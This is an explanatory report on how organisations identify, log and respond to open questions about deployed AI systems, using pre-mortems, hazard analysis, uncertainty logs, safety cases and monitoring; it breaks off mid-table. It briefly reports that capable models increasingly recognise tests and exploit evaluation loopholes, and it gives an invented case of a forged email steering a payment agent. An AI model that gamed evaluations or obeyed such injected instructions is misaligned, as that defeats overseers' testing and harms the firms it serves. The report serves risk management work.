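# How Organisations Surface and Respond to Unresolved Uncertainty About Deployed AI Systems

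## What stays uncertain once an AI system is in use

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) put systems into service while some questions about them are still open. A bank that switches on a new fraud filter may not know how often it will block honest customers who are travelling, and the vendor may not know either. Such a question is an unresolved uncertainty if it concerns the system's behaviour or effects, matters to a decision, and cannot be answered with current evidence. Responsiveness is an organisation's ability to notice, discuss and act on such a question before it leads to harm.

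A deployed AI system is a model (the trained program that turns inputs into outputs) in real use, together with the software, people and procedures around it. Even with a good model, the bank's filter may hurt customers because nobody answers the phone number on the "card blocked" message. A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses an AI system in its own work or services. The European Union's AI Act draws much the same distinction in its definitions, which appear online as the European Commission's *Article 3*. A "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its authority, except for private, non-professional use. One company can be both. When they are separate, the developer can change the model but seldom meets the people it affects, while the deployer meets those people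 daily but usually cannot change the model.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has contributed most to the vocabulary of harm, drawing on more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The paper defines an AI hazard as something that could plausibly lead to an incident, and it counts near misses as hazards.

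In day-to-day work, it helps to distinguish near misses from hazards. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so, such as a refund assistant having no upper limit on what it may pay out. This condition may last for months. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a clerk stopping a £40,000 refund just before it leaves. That event has a date and a witness, so somebody can investigate it. Within an organisation, it is useful to count any event in which the system broke a safety rule as an incident, even if nobody came to harm.

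### Risk, uncertainty and the questions nobody has asked

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) gave the standard account of uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not know the distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This definition fits Knight's first kind of case but is of little use in the second, where nobody has a probability to combine with the severity.

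Both risk and true uncertainty turn up in the same system. Suppose a firm has checked 10,000 invoices that an AI system read and found 80 errors. It can expect about eight errors in the next thousand, provided that the invoices and the system stay the same. It has no such basis for predicting how the system will handle invoices from a country the firm has never traded with, because the 10,000 checks included none. The firm can turn some of that uncertainty into risk by collecting cases, and Knight thought that even true uncertainties become somewhat more regular when grouped. But after a model update, the old cases may no longer belong in the same group as new ones, because they came from a different system.

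Knight also warned that people facing a single decision express their opinions as odds and treat them like any other probability. In any safety meeting, an estimate of "about five per cent" may therefore rest on a count of thousands of cases or on one engineer's hunch, and people can't tell which from the figure alone.

An organisation can list the questions that someone has asked, but some questions have occurred to nobody. Knight allowed for these in a last category of events so unexpected that failing to foresee them is hardly an error of judgement. The usual example is the motor car, whose makers in 1908 could not have listed lead in petrol as an open question about public health because they had no reason to think of it. An organisation cannot assign an owner to such a question or say what would settle it. It can only watch for surprises and keep enough spare capacity to deal with them.

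### Why testing before release leaves questions open

Testing before release shows how a system behaves under the test conditions. Once the system is in use, both the system and the conditions begin to change. The following cases are invented but ordinary.

A housing charity tests an advice chatbot with its own staff, who write clear questions in office hours. After release, it receives messages the tests did not cover, from tenants writing at two in the morning, in a second language, with an eviction notice in hand. Good results on harder questions would not have shown that the chatbot could handle these messages. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", excellent at some difficult tasks and poor at others that look simpler.

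In March, an insurer approves a tool that summarises claims. In June, the developer replaces the underlying model, and the summaries become more fluent but begin to leave out older medical conditions. The March results are now evidence about a system that is no longer in use. European law treats some larger changes as a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. A series of smaller updates may never meet this definition, even though together they produce a different tool.

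Interactions are harder to test for, because the other party is often outside the organisation. For example, two online shops might each use software that sets prices slightly above the rival's. Each program could behave well in its own tests, but together they would raise the price of a common medicine week after week. Perset and Aranda include interactions between AI systems in their definitions of both incident and hazard. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that the most consequential harms often arise from combinations of models, incentives and users that are unobjectionable individually. Paz's argument is conceptual and doesn't include a count of cases, so "often" is a judgement.

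Finally, a test can measure the wrong thing. For example, if a telephone company scores its support assistant by the share of calls that end without a transfer to a human, the score can rise partly because callers give up. The most capable models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

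More and better testing would shrink all of these gaps but not close them, because some of the missing evidence doesn't exist until the system is in use.

### Where the aim of responsiveness comes from

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology early in its life but know too little about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are plain, change is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out this argument as a formal dilemma with a "prediction horn" and a "control horn". Control becomes hard because of entrenchment, in which other things come to depend on the technology and have to be altered along with it. The same happens on a small scale inside a deployer. For example, an office that has let go the staff who sorted the post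 by hand cannot simply switch off the software that replaced them.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was futile, so he focused on making technologies easier to change once their effects are known. He recommended "corrigible" decisions, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list further remedies from his work, among them keeping several technical options open and building systems whose performance suffers little from error. They also trace corrigibility into later writing on responsible innovation, where it is called "responsiveness".

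The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reached a similar conclusion by studying risk. His 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, as quoted in Reason's *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007), contrasts two strategies. In anticipation, a central mind exercises control by trying to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, for example by banning a drug. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". Wildavsky held that resilience is usually better.

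A third line of work began with organisations that seemed already to have solved the problem. Roberts, one of the founders of the field, recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying them in the mid-1980s. They became known as high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with few serious accidents. The early cases included air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and an aircraft carrier. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) drew five principles from such organisations. Staff treat any small lapse as a possible symptom of something larger (preoccupation with failure), distrust tidy explanations (reluctance to simplify) and watch what is happening at the front line (sensitivity to operations). They also maintain the skills and spare resources needed to recover (commitment to resilience)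 and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decisions, whatever their rank (deference to expertise). The first three principles help an organisation anticipate trouble and the other two help contain it, so the scheme only partly supports Wildavsky's side of the argument.

Weick and Sutcliffe explain the principles through a planned fire that escaped. In May 2000 a crew lit it at Cerro Grande, New Mexico, to clear 300 acres of dangerous undergrowth. The plan relied on a complexity score that the man in charge had calculated correctly, but from the wrong scale, posted online by mistake. The right scale would have rated the job moderate to high in difficulty instead of low to moderate, and would have required more people in reserve. During the first night part of the fire proved hard to put out, and the exhausted crew had to be cut to six. At three in the morning the man in charge asked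 for twenty fresh firefighters by seven. The dispatcher could not approve the request until a supervisor came on shift, and the firefighters arrived at eleven. By one that afternoon the fire had escaped. Two days later high winds drove it into Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes.

These lessons carry over to AI only up to a point. The essay *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* points out that mistakes on a flight deck tend to show quickly and that crews do roughly the same job repeatedly. Feedback in AI research is much looser. The lessons probably fit a deployer that handles thousands of similar cases a week better than a developer training a new kind of model. Whether programmes built on the principles reduce accidents is a separate empirical question.

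### When a response comes soon enough

The case for relying on responsiveness is strong. Anticipation protects people only against dangers somebody has imagined, whereas a trained team with spare staff and a way to switch the system off is useful against many dangers, including ones nobody has named. Using a system also produces knowledge that delaying it does not. CEI's *Risks in the Modern World*, a paper from an American free-market advocacy group, summarises Wildavsky's argument that people become safer by trying things and learning from their mistakes, and that demanding "trial without error" prevents the learning along with the error. Plans can also cause harm, because people who have a plan tend to interpret events to fit it. Caution harms people too, but the harm is harder to see. For example, accident reports do not include the patients who would have benefited from a drug that a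 regulator kept off the market.

Some mistakes, however, cannot be corrected. A death cannot be reversed, and a hospital cannot make published medical records private again. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can correct the next version but cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. Wildavsky recognised this problem ten years before his book, when he and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that where the slightest error might spread into catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover".

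Croy objects instead that correctability costs money. Somebody must decide how much to spend on monitoring, spare capacity and alternative systems. The money is wasted if the mistakes ahead are rare or trivial, and a less flexible route may be reasonable when a problem is urgent. That decision therefore requires some ability to predict, which Collingridge had given up on. Croy answers that prediction is a matter of degree, because many technologies are less opaque than the motor car was in 1908, and experience often eventually lets people reliably predict the dangers of a failure.

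These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different speeds of harm. Collingridge's own test of an easily controlled system was that correcting an error takes little time and that the error costs little meanwhile. A simplified version of it gives a usable condition:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to unacceptable harm

The total response time and the time to harm are both measured from the start of the fault. Within the response, the time to decide is measured from detection, and the time to act from the decision. If the condition holds, an organisation can reasonably release a system with the question still open and correct it later. If it doesn't hold, the organisation has to prevent the fault, limit the damage in advance, or hold the system back.

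Suppose a landlord uses an AI system to rank tenants' repair requests, and an update makes it rank reports of damp too low. After about 60 days of neglect, some flats would be unfit to live in. A member of staff reads a sample of low-ranked requests each week and notices the pattern within 21 days. The repairs manager and the supplier take 7 days to agree on what to do, and restoring the earlier version and sending crews to the missed flats takes another 14. The total is 42 days, about 18 days before the flats would become unfit. If staff read the sample only once a quarter, detection alone could take 90 days, and the repairs would come too late even if everyone then worked just as fast.

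In an invented example, a wholesaler pays its suppliers through an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own using other software. A forged email persuades the agent to send payments to a thief, and within 60 minutes the losses exceed what the firm can bear. An alert appears after 10 minutes, but reaching a manager and getting a decision takes another 40, and cutting off the agent's access takes 20 more, so the response finishes ten minutes too late. A faster alert would barely help. It would help much more to agree beforehand that this alert automatically suspends all payments, which removes the wait for a decision and shortens the response to perhaps 11 minutes. The firm can also give itself more time to respond by holding every payment to a new account for a day. At Cerro Grande, too, the signs came early, and the delay came from getting a decision and a crew.

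Under this condition, the objection about irreversible harm is decisive for models whose copies nobody can recall, because faster detection cannot make up for an unlimited delay in acting. The developer has to settle the serious questions before release or accept that it cannot correct its answers afterwards. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, accordingly proposes that public bodies classify each use of AI partly by whether its errors are reversible, and that where uncertainty is high they decide in advance which observations will trigger stricter controls.

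The condition is a simplification. Harm usually builds up gradually, someone has to decide what counts as unacceptable, and the people affected may disagree. The times also vary, so an organisation should test the condition against a bad week, with the manager on leave, rather than an average one. Croy's objection also applies here, because the time to harm is itself a forecast. If nobody has asked a question, there is no forecast for it, and the best an organisation can do is keep its own three times short and expand a system's use in steps.

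The work follows the order of the sum. An organisation first lists the questions it knows to be open, so that people know what to look for, and then watches the system in use for both expected signs and surprises. Anyone who notices something must be able to raise it with a person who has the authority to respond. A doubt that isn't passed on adds to the time to decide, just as an absent manager does. Someone then decides what to do while the answer is still missing, and someone carries out the decision by limiting, changing or withdrawing the system. The organisation also opens this work to outside review, because people who estimate how quickly they would respond are rarely the best judges of that estimate.

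## Listing and recording what is not known

A hypothetical network of clinics receives 50,000 messages a week from patients about symptoms, prescriptions and appointments. Nurses used to read them in order of arrival. Now an AI assistant from an outside supplier ranks them by urgency, and the nurses start at the top. In general testing before release, the assistant missed 4% of urgent messages by ranking them as routine. About 5,000 of the weekly messages come from patients writing in a second language, and about 50 of those are urgent. Nobody tested the assistant separately on this group's messages. A few weeks after release, two nurses review ten urgent messages from the group and find that the assistant ranked two of them as routine. They suspect that it misses 20% of the group's urgent messages.

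The assistant misses two urgent messages a week from non-native writers if the general figure holds for them, and ten if the nurses are right. The test result does not rule out the higher number. Suppose one in ten of the urgent test messages came from non-native writers. The assistant could have missed 20% of those and only 2.2% of the rest, and the overall miss rate would still have been 4%.

The network could have listed this question before release. Organisations have several methods for finding such questions, which differ widely in cost and in the evidence supporting them.

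### Assumptions, and signs that they are failing

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for US Army planning as the Cold War ended. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and keep those that are both important and vulnerable. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly were it false, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. For each one, planners define a signpost, which is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is weakening. They then look for shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar's later book of the same name gives the example of someone with an unreliable car and a dinner date. Having the car repaired is a shaping action,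 and asking a neighbour in advance about borrowing theirs is a hedging action.

The clinic network assumes that its test messages resembled the ones patients send. A signpost for that assumption could be a rise in non-native writers' share of live messages to well above their share of the test set. Adding more of their messages to the test would be a shaping action. Keeping enough nurses in practice at sorting the queue by hand would be a hedge.

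The assumptions that matter most may be ones nobody has written down. Dewar and colleagues counted 23 assumptions in an Army plan for future warfare, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Looking back at a sample, they judged that only the implicit ones were arguably important, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective in battle. To find such assumptions, they advise asking what would have to be true for each choice in a plan to be right. The clinics' nurses start at the top of the queue and stop when the shift ends, which is right only if nothing urgent is near the bottom. Dewar also suggests showing the list to a newcomer with the note "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", because people enjoy adding an obvious one that the planners forgot.

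There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, so they ask whether planners find it useful instead. The reported successes come from the method's developers, and some were only partial. Late in 2000, for example, the developers pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue, but the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. Still, a small team with a written plan can make a first pass in an afternoon. That is worth the time when the system or its users are changing, and the team should repeat the exercise when the supplier updates the model. Dewar expects the method to add little in stable conditions.

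### Imagining that the failure has happened

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem as the opposite of a post-mortem. As he explains in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the team assumes that the project has already failed and asks what went wrong, whereas in an ordinary review it asks what might go wrong. *The Pre-Mortem*, an instruction sheet for the US National Weather Service taken from an earlier book by Klein, allows about an hour for the exercise.

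At the clinics, the project manager would go through the plan, then announce the imagined disaster: "It is October. A patient with a blood infection wrote to us twice, and nobody opened either message for three days." Everyone writes down reasons for the failure on their own, including any they would normally be too polite to mention. A receptionist might write that the patient described the fever in words translated from Portuguese. Starting with the manager, they take turns reading out one reason until the lists run out. Afterwards the manager uses the reasons to strengthen the plan.

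In *The premortem*, Collins reviews the research and calls it thin. Klein's article rests on one experiment, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). People asked to explain a future event as if it had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people asked to explain it as something that might happen. Klein described this as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons for future outcomes, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

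Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and assigned them to five conditions. Some did a pre-mortem, while others listed pros and cons or only cons. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as those two methods did. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. The result is useful for teams that are too sure of themselves, but the experiment does not establish whether the plan deserved less confidence, and lowering confidence is an improvement only if it did.

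Later work comes closer to what a deployer needs to know. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into small teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks of fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team was trained in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem, and a panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They also found more of the damaging surprises that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise.

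The pre-mortem's advantage over other structured methods is less clear. In Peabody's thesis *Improving Planning* (2017), 72 people produced about as many reasons and solutions with a pre-mortem as with a method in which they were asked for the worst case, though the reasons were of different kinds. In a second experiment, with 82 people and a more complex, unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. In a third, teams of army cadets who used it committed fewer fouls in field exercises than teams using the standard military process, and took no longer. In *Premortem*, a study of 43 students, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found no significant difference in confidence between working in groups and working alone. So small a study could have missed a real difference, but the result gives some support for collecting reasons by email when, for example, a clinic cannot free its night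 staff for a meeting.

Finding reasons for failure is also easier than acting on them. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams that found an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams simplified their games. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who ran pre-mortems on government strategies, warn of the opposite danger, that participants can use the exercise to weaken a plan or drag it out in a futile effort to remove all risk. Long-time users tend to like the method. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and reported that they had greatly improved the finding of risks, although a review by users is weaker evidence than a controlled trial. A pre-mortem takes an hour and is worth doing for almost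 any deployment, provided that someone is responsible for following up the reasons it produces.

### Hazard analysis of the whole system

Hazard analysis takes people through a system in a fixed order, so it depends less than a pre-mortem does on what participants happen to think of. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a version called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. On this view, an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts together do not keep the system within safe limits.

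The analysts start with the losses they want to prevent. At the clinics, the loss is a patient coming to harm while a message waits, and the hazard is an urgent message staying unread for longer than is safe. Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs whom and what information comes back. The assistant sorts the nurses' queue, the nurses contact patients, a manager sets the staffing, and the supplier changes the model. The analysts then ask how each of these control actions could be unsafe. It could be missing when needed, be the wrong action, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or go on too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could come about, including what the person responsible would have believed, or what information the program would have had, at the time.

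Drawing this structure for the clinics and asking the question about timing would reveal two faults that no test of the model alone would find. A nurse who finds an urgent message in the routine queue rings the patient but does not tell the manager or the supplier, so neither can learn that the ranking was wrong. The assistant may also correctly rank a message at the top at seven in the evening, but if the last nurse has gone home, nobody reads it until morning.

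A full analysis takes days or weeks and needs someone who knows the method. That effort is justified when failure could seriously hurt people and several people and programs share control, as at the clinics. It would be excessive for a tool that drafts meeting minutes. Most experience with such methods comes from fields other than AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers have so far applied comparatively little of the well-established literature on system safety and hazard analysis to the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

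### Red teams from outside engineering

A red team is a group that looks for ways a system could fail or do harm. In AI, this has mostly meant engineers trying to provoke a model into bad answers. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that this is too narrow. They want teams to examine the whole system, including the incentives of the organisation running it, and to start by asking whether AI is needed at all. Engineers would probe the model, policy experts would look for conflicts with regulation, and specialists in the field where the system is used would judge what happens in practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also argues for diverse teams, reasoning that their members share assumptions more openly and so bring problems to light.

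At the clinics, the most useful outsider might be an interpreter. Many languages have their own idioms for pain and distress, and an interpreter could write fifty messages in the English that speakers of those languages would use, while an engineer would be more likely to test spelling mistakes. A patients' advocate might ask what happens to someone who stops writing because their last message went unanswered.

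*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which groups of four or five people examined an imaginary AI system for detecting disease outbreaks. Each group combined biologists, AI developers, officials and security experts as far as possible. The groups spent about an hour proposing a useful capability, another planning to misuse it as attackers, and a third working out how to introduce it safely. They thought attackers would more realistically flood the system with false alarms, either to distract from a real outbreak or to destroy trust in the system, than use it to design more dangerous germs, which public debate had concentrated on at the time. They found that the capabilities they were discussing would make designing such germs slower and more complicated. Participants also seemed more candid about problems because they knew they would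 later get a chance to fix them. The workshop had no comparison group, so it cannot show that engineers alone would have missed the false-alarm attack.

Mixed red teaming takes time from people who are hard to recruit, and Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to harmful content can distress them. It is worth doing when the people who will use or attack the system differ from those who built it. For a small deployer, one paid afternoon with an interpreter could be enough.

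### What the lists leave out

All four methods depend on people thinking of the risks, and those who build models worry about some harms much more than others. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), collected about 461,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, from the sharing platform Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substance, mostly because the developer had left the template's request for details unchanged. The researchers catalogued 2,863 distinct risks from the rest. They also compared all the risks that developers mentioned with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harm.

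| Kind of harm | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers were right to worry about bias and technical failure, which account for about half the incidents, but they largely overlooked fraud and manipulation. Academic lists of AI risks covered malicious use better (17%) but included little on misinformation (6%).

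The comparison counts 37,401 mentions, including many copies of the same text, so a paragraph counts again each time it is copied. Copying does not explain the gap on malicious use, though, because malicious use also has a 4% share in the catalogue without duplicates. The incident figures are biased too, because journalists are more likely to report a scam with a faked video than a slow loss of skill among office workers. A low share of incidents therefore does not show that a harm is rare.

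Many entries were also too vague to use. Developers wrote that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion", which is true of any model and gives a deployer nothing to check. Rao and colleagues recommend describing, for every risk, at least the situation in which the harm might occur.

One explanation for the gaps is that people bring their own assumptions about harm to the exercise. De Miguel Velazquez (2025), in *Beyond Templates*, describes teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organisation, where some staff worried mainly about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, and others about bias and overreliance. Their arguments often echoed those in the media. The paper proposes a survey and interviews to study such influences but has no results yet, so the explanation remains untested. It cites earlier findings that 69% of real-world AI harms arise when people interact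 with AI, while under 10% of safety evaluations deal with such interaction. It also cites a review showing that researchers usually test whether tools for anticipating harm are easy to use, and seldom test whether they work.

A team can partly correct for this by comparing its finished list with recorded incidents in its own field and asking what people will do once they know how the system behaves. For example, patients at the clinics may learn that the words "chest pain" bring a quick reply and start putting them in requests for repeat prescriptions. The assistant would rank those requests as urgent, as intended, and real emergencies would wait behind them.

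### Keeping an uncertainty log

The useful results of these exercises belong in an uncertainty log, a list of open questions, each with at least an owner, a review date and a statement of what would settle it. Without an owner, everyone can assume somebody else is looking into the question, and without a review date, the owner can put it off indefinitely. Writing down in advance what would settle the question makes it harder to accept whatever reassuring evidence turns up first.

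A fuller entry also gives the version of the system, the people who could be harmed, the decision that depends on the answer, and the evidence on both sides. It separates likelihood, which is how probable the organisation thinks something is, from confidence, which is how strong it thinks the grounds for that estimate are. Readers can then tell a figure based on many cases from the kind of hunch that Knight warned about. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses separate scales in its reports for the same reason. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, while confidence ranges from very low to very high, depending on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

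When an organisation has low confidence in an estimate, gathering more evidence is often a good use of money because even a little could change the estimate a lot, whereas further study mostly delays the decision if confidence is already high.

The clinic network's entry might look like this. All details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the assistant miss a larger share of urgent messages from non-native writers than the 4% it missed in general testing? |
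| Raised | 2 March, by two nurses |
| System | Current version of the assistant, with nurses reading from the top of the queue |
| Possible harm | Patients with urgent symptoms wait as if their messages were routine. About 50 urgent messages a week come from this group. At 4% the assistant misses 2 of them, and at 20% it misses 10. |
| Decision that depends on it | Whether the assistant may go on ranking this group's messages without a second check |
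| Evidence so far | The general test had no separate result for this group. In a look back, the assistant had missed 2 of 10 urgent messages. The nurses did not choose the ten at random. |
| Likelihood | About 70% that the miss rate for this group is more than twice the general rate, that is, above 8% |
| Confidence | Low, because the estimate rests mainly on ten messages |
| What would settle it | The miss rate on about 200 urgent messages from this group, chosen without regard to how the assistant ranked them |
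| Owner | Head of nursing |
| Next review | 16 March |
| Status | Open, with no interim measure yet |

Even if the ten messages had been a random sample, two misses would fit a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56% (95% interval). The sample was probably also biased, because the nurses may have started with cases that already looked wrong. A sample of 200 urgent messages would make it easy to tell a miss rate of 4%, or about eight misses, from a rate of 20%, or about 40. But only one in a hundred of this group's messages is urgent, so finding 200 in the live queue would mean reading about 20,000 messages, which is everything the group sends in four weeks. The owner therefore has to be someone who can assign staff to the work.

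A log can also grow too long to use. Dewar and colleagues faced the same problem with assumptions, and remarked that 2,000 was clearly too many. They advised planners to err on the side of including assumptions and to leave any cuts to the organisation's leaders, or at least to make them with the leaders' authority. Similarly, an analyst may merge duplicate questions in a log, but a manager responsible for the system should approve dropping a question and record the reason.

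Some questions have no obvious measure, such as whether the clinics' nurses are gradually losing the ability to recognise an unusual emergency because the assistant does the sorting. MEASURE 3.2 in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use as a checklist, covers risks that are difficult to assess with available techniques or have no metric yet. It calls for organisations to have considered ways of tracking these risks. This is a weak requirement, since a firm could consider tracking a risk and then decide not to. NIST's explanation, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.2* reproduces, is more definite and suggests making systematic tracking, including new ways of measuring, part of regular monitoring. A related item, MEASURE 1.1, requires organisations to properly document the risks they will not or cannot measure.

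*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) goes further and includes tracking important risks, even those that nobody can yet measure, among its minimum steps for developers of large models. For a deployer, being unable to measure a risk is therefore a reason to keep its entry open. The clinics could log the question about nurses' skills, record any missed emergencies that bear on it, and set a date to look again for a test. One possible test is to have nurses sort a small batch of old messages without the assistant every few months.

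### Safety cases and remaining doubts

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It shows how the questions that a log lists separately affect the decision whether to use the system. Nuclear and railway operators have long written safety cases, and some AI developers now publish related arguments in their risk reports. The clinics' safety case might claim that the assistant is safe enough to order the nurses' queue, partly because it misses at most 5% of urgent messages. The evidence for that limit would be the general test, in which the assistant missed 4%.

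People who write such arguments tend to look for evidence in their favour. To counter this, they can add defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false. The nurses' look back is a defeater for the 5% claim because it suggests the claim is false for one group of patients. Another defeater might be that a single tired doctor decided which test messages counted as urgent, which would cast doubt on the evidence. The reasoning can also be faulty even when the claim and the evidence are both sound. For example, an average of 4% for all patients doesn't support the conclusion that every group of patients is safe.

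The people writing the case then have to address each defeater openly. They may find evidence that answers it, such as a result of 4% on the 200 messages. They may narrow the claim, so that the case supports using the assistant only for native writers. If neither is possible, the defeater stays in the document as a residual doubt, with a link to the log entry and the name of the person who accepted it. Anyone who has to approve the system can then see what the approval depends on, and when the log entry changes, the network knows which part of the argument to reopen.

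Writing a full safety case takes a lot of work, and organisations can produce one just for show, as they can with a log. A small deployer with a low-risk tool could instead write one page with the main claim, the evidence and the two or three strongest defeaters. Even one page would have exposed the gap in the clinics' test, because someone would have had to write down why an average should apply to everyone.

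### Written doubts as evidence in court

A log of doubts also records what an organisation knew and when. If a patient was harmed and sued the clinics, the patient's lawyers might obtain the entry of 2 March and argue that the network suspected a dangerous fault but left the assistant running. Fear of disclosure already affects how people do this work. Miller and Rosenblum worried about leaks to the press and Congress, so they ran their government pre-mortems quietly in a trusted group and kept no written record.

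The danger is real, but keeping doubts off paper gives less protection than it appears to. The two nurses can testify about what they found, and they have probably mentioned it in emails. Courts in negligence cases commonly consider what a careful organisation should have known as well as what this one knew, so ignorance is not a dependable defence. Without a record, the clinics would also struggle to show that anyone had weighed the risk and responded sensibly, and the next head of nursing would not know that the question existed.

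A doubt left unanswered in the log for months is probably the worst thing a court could find, so the best protection is to answer each entry, even if the answer is a reasoned decision to wait two weeks for better evidence. It also helps to record the finding accurately, as in "Two of ten urgent messages ranked as routine, sample not random", rather than write "the assistant is dangerous", which the evidence does not yet support.

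The organisation should take legal advice on the rules where it operates. Many legal systems protect confidential communication with a lawyer to get legal advice, but that protection does not usually cover the underlying facts. Some also protect certain reports about patient safety. Sending the whole log through the lawyers to keep it secret would be a mistake if the nurses could then no longer read it.

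Rough notes from a pre-mortem deserve different treatment because they describe imagined disasters and are easy to quote out of context. The team can move the plausible scenarios into the log and discard the rest on a schedule set in advance. It must stop discarding them once it expects a lawsuit, because destroying relevant records then can bring penalties and looks far worse than the notes would have.

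## Noticing signs of trouble after release

The clinic network has logged one doubt about its assistant and what would settle it. The assistant still ranks 50,000 messages a week, and it may be going wrong in ways nobody has logged. Staff can learn of such problems from automatic counts, reading samples of messages, complaints, colleagues' observations and near misses.

### What each source can and cannot show

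In usage monitoring, software counts what the system does, such as how many messages it ranks as urgent and how long each one waits. The counts cover every message and cost little once they are running. If the share ranked urgent halves on the morning after an update, the manager can find out by lunchtime. But the counts don't reveal errors that leave the totals unchanged. If non-native writers send 50 urgent messages in a week, the assistant might rank ten of them as routine and ten routine messages as urgent, and the number ranked urgent would still be 50.

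A nurse who reads the messages can catch such errors, but they are rare. The assistant ranks about 4,950 of the group's messages as routine each week, and even if it misses 20% of the urgent ones, only ten of the 4,950 are urgent. A random sample of 200 would contain 0.4 urgent messages on average, so in two weeks out of three the nurse would find none. She would find more errors by choosing messages that are more likely to be misranked, such as those from patients who wrote again within a day, but she could no longer estimate the overall miss rate directly from her sample. Another AI model could read all 4,950 overnight for very little money, but if it misinterprets the same translated idioms as the assistant, it will make the same mistakes.

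Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. But they come late, and only from people who know something went wrong and can say so. A patient whose message sat unread may assume the clinic was busy, and someone who struggles to describe a fever in English will also struggle with a complaint form. A low number of complaints from a group of patients is therefore weak evidence that the group is well served.

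Staff often notice a problem early and can describe its context. A receptionist, for example, may notice that the same patients keep telephoning the day after they write in. But staff usually can't say how common the pattern is, because they remember the unusual cases and not the hundreds of ordinary ones. They also tend to become less attentive as they come to trust a tool.

| Source | Catches | Tends to miss | Main cost |
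|---|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | Sudden changes in volumes, waiting times or the share ranked urgent | Errors that leave the totals unchanged | Setting up the counts and checking false alarms |
| Sampled human review | Wrong rankings that a nurse recognises on reading | Rare errors, unless the sample is very large | Skilled staff time |
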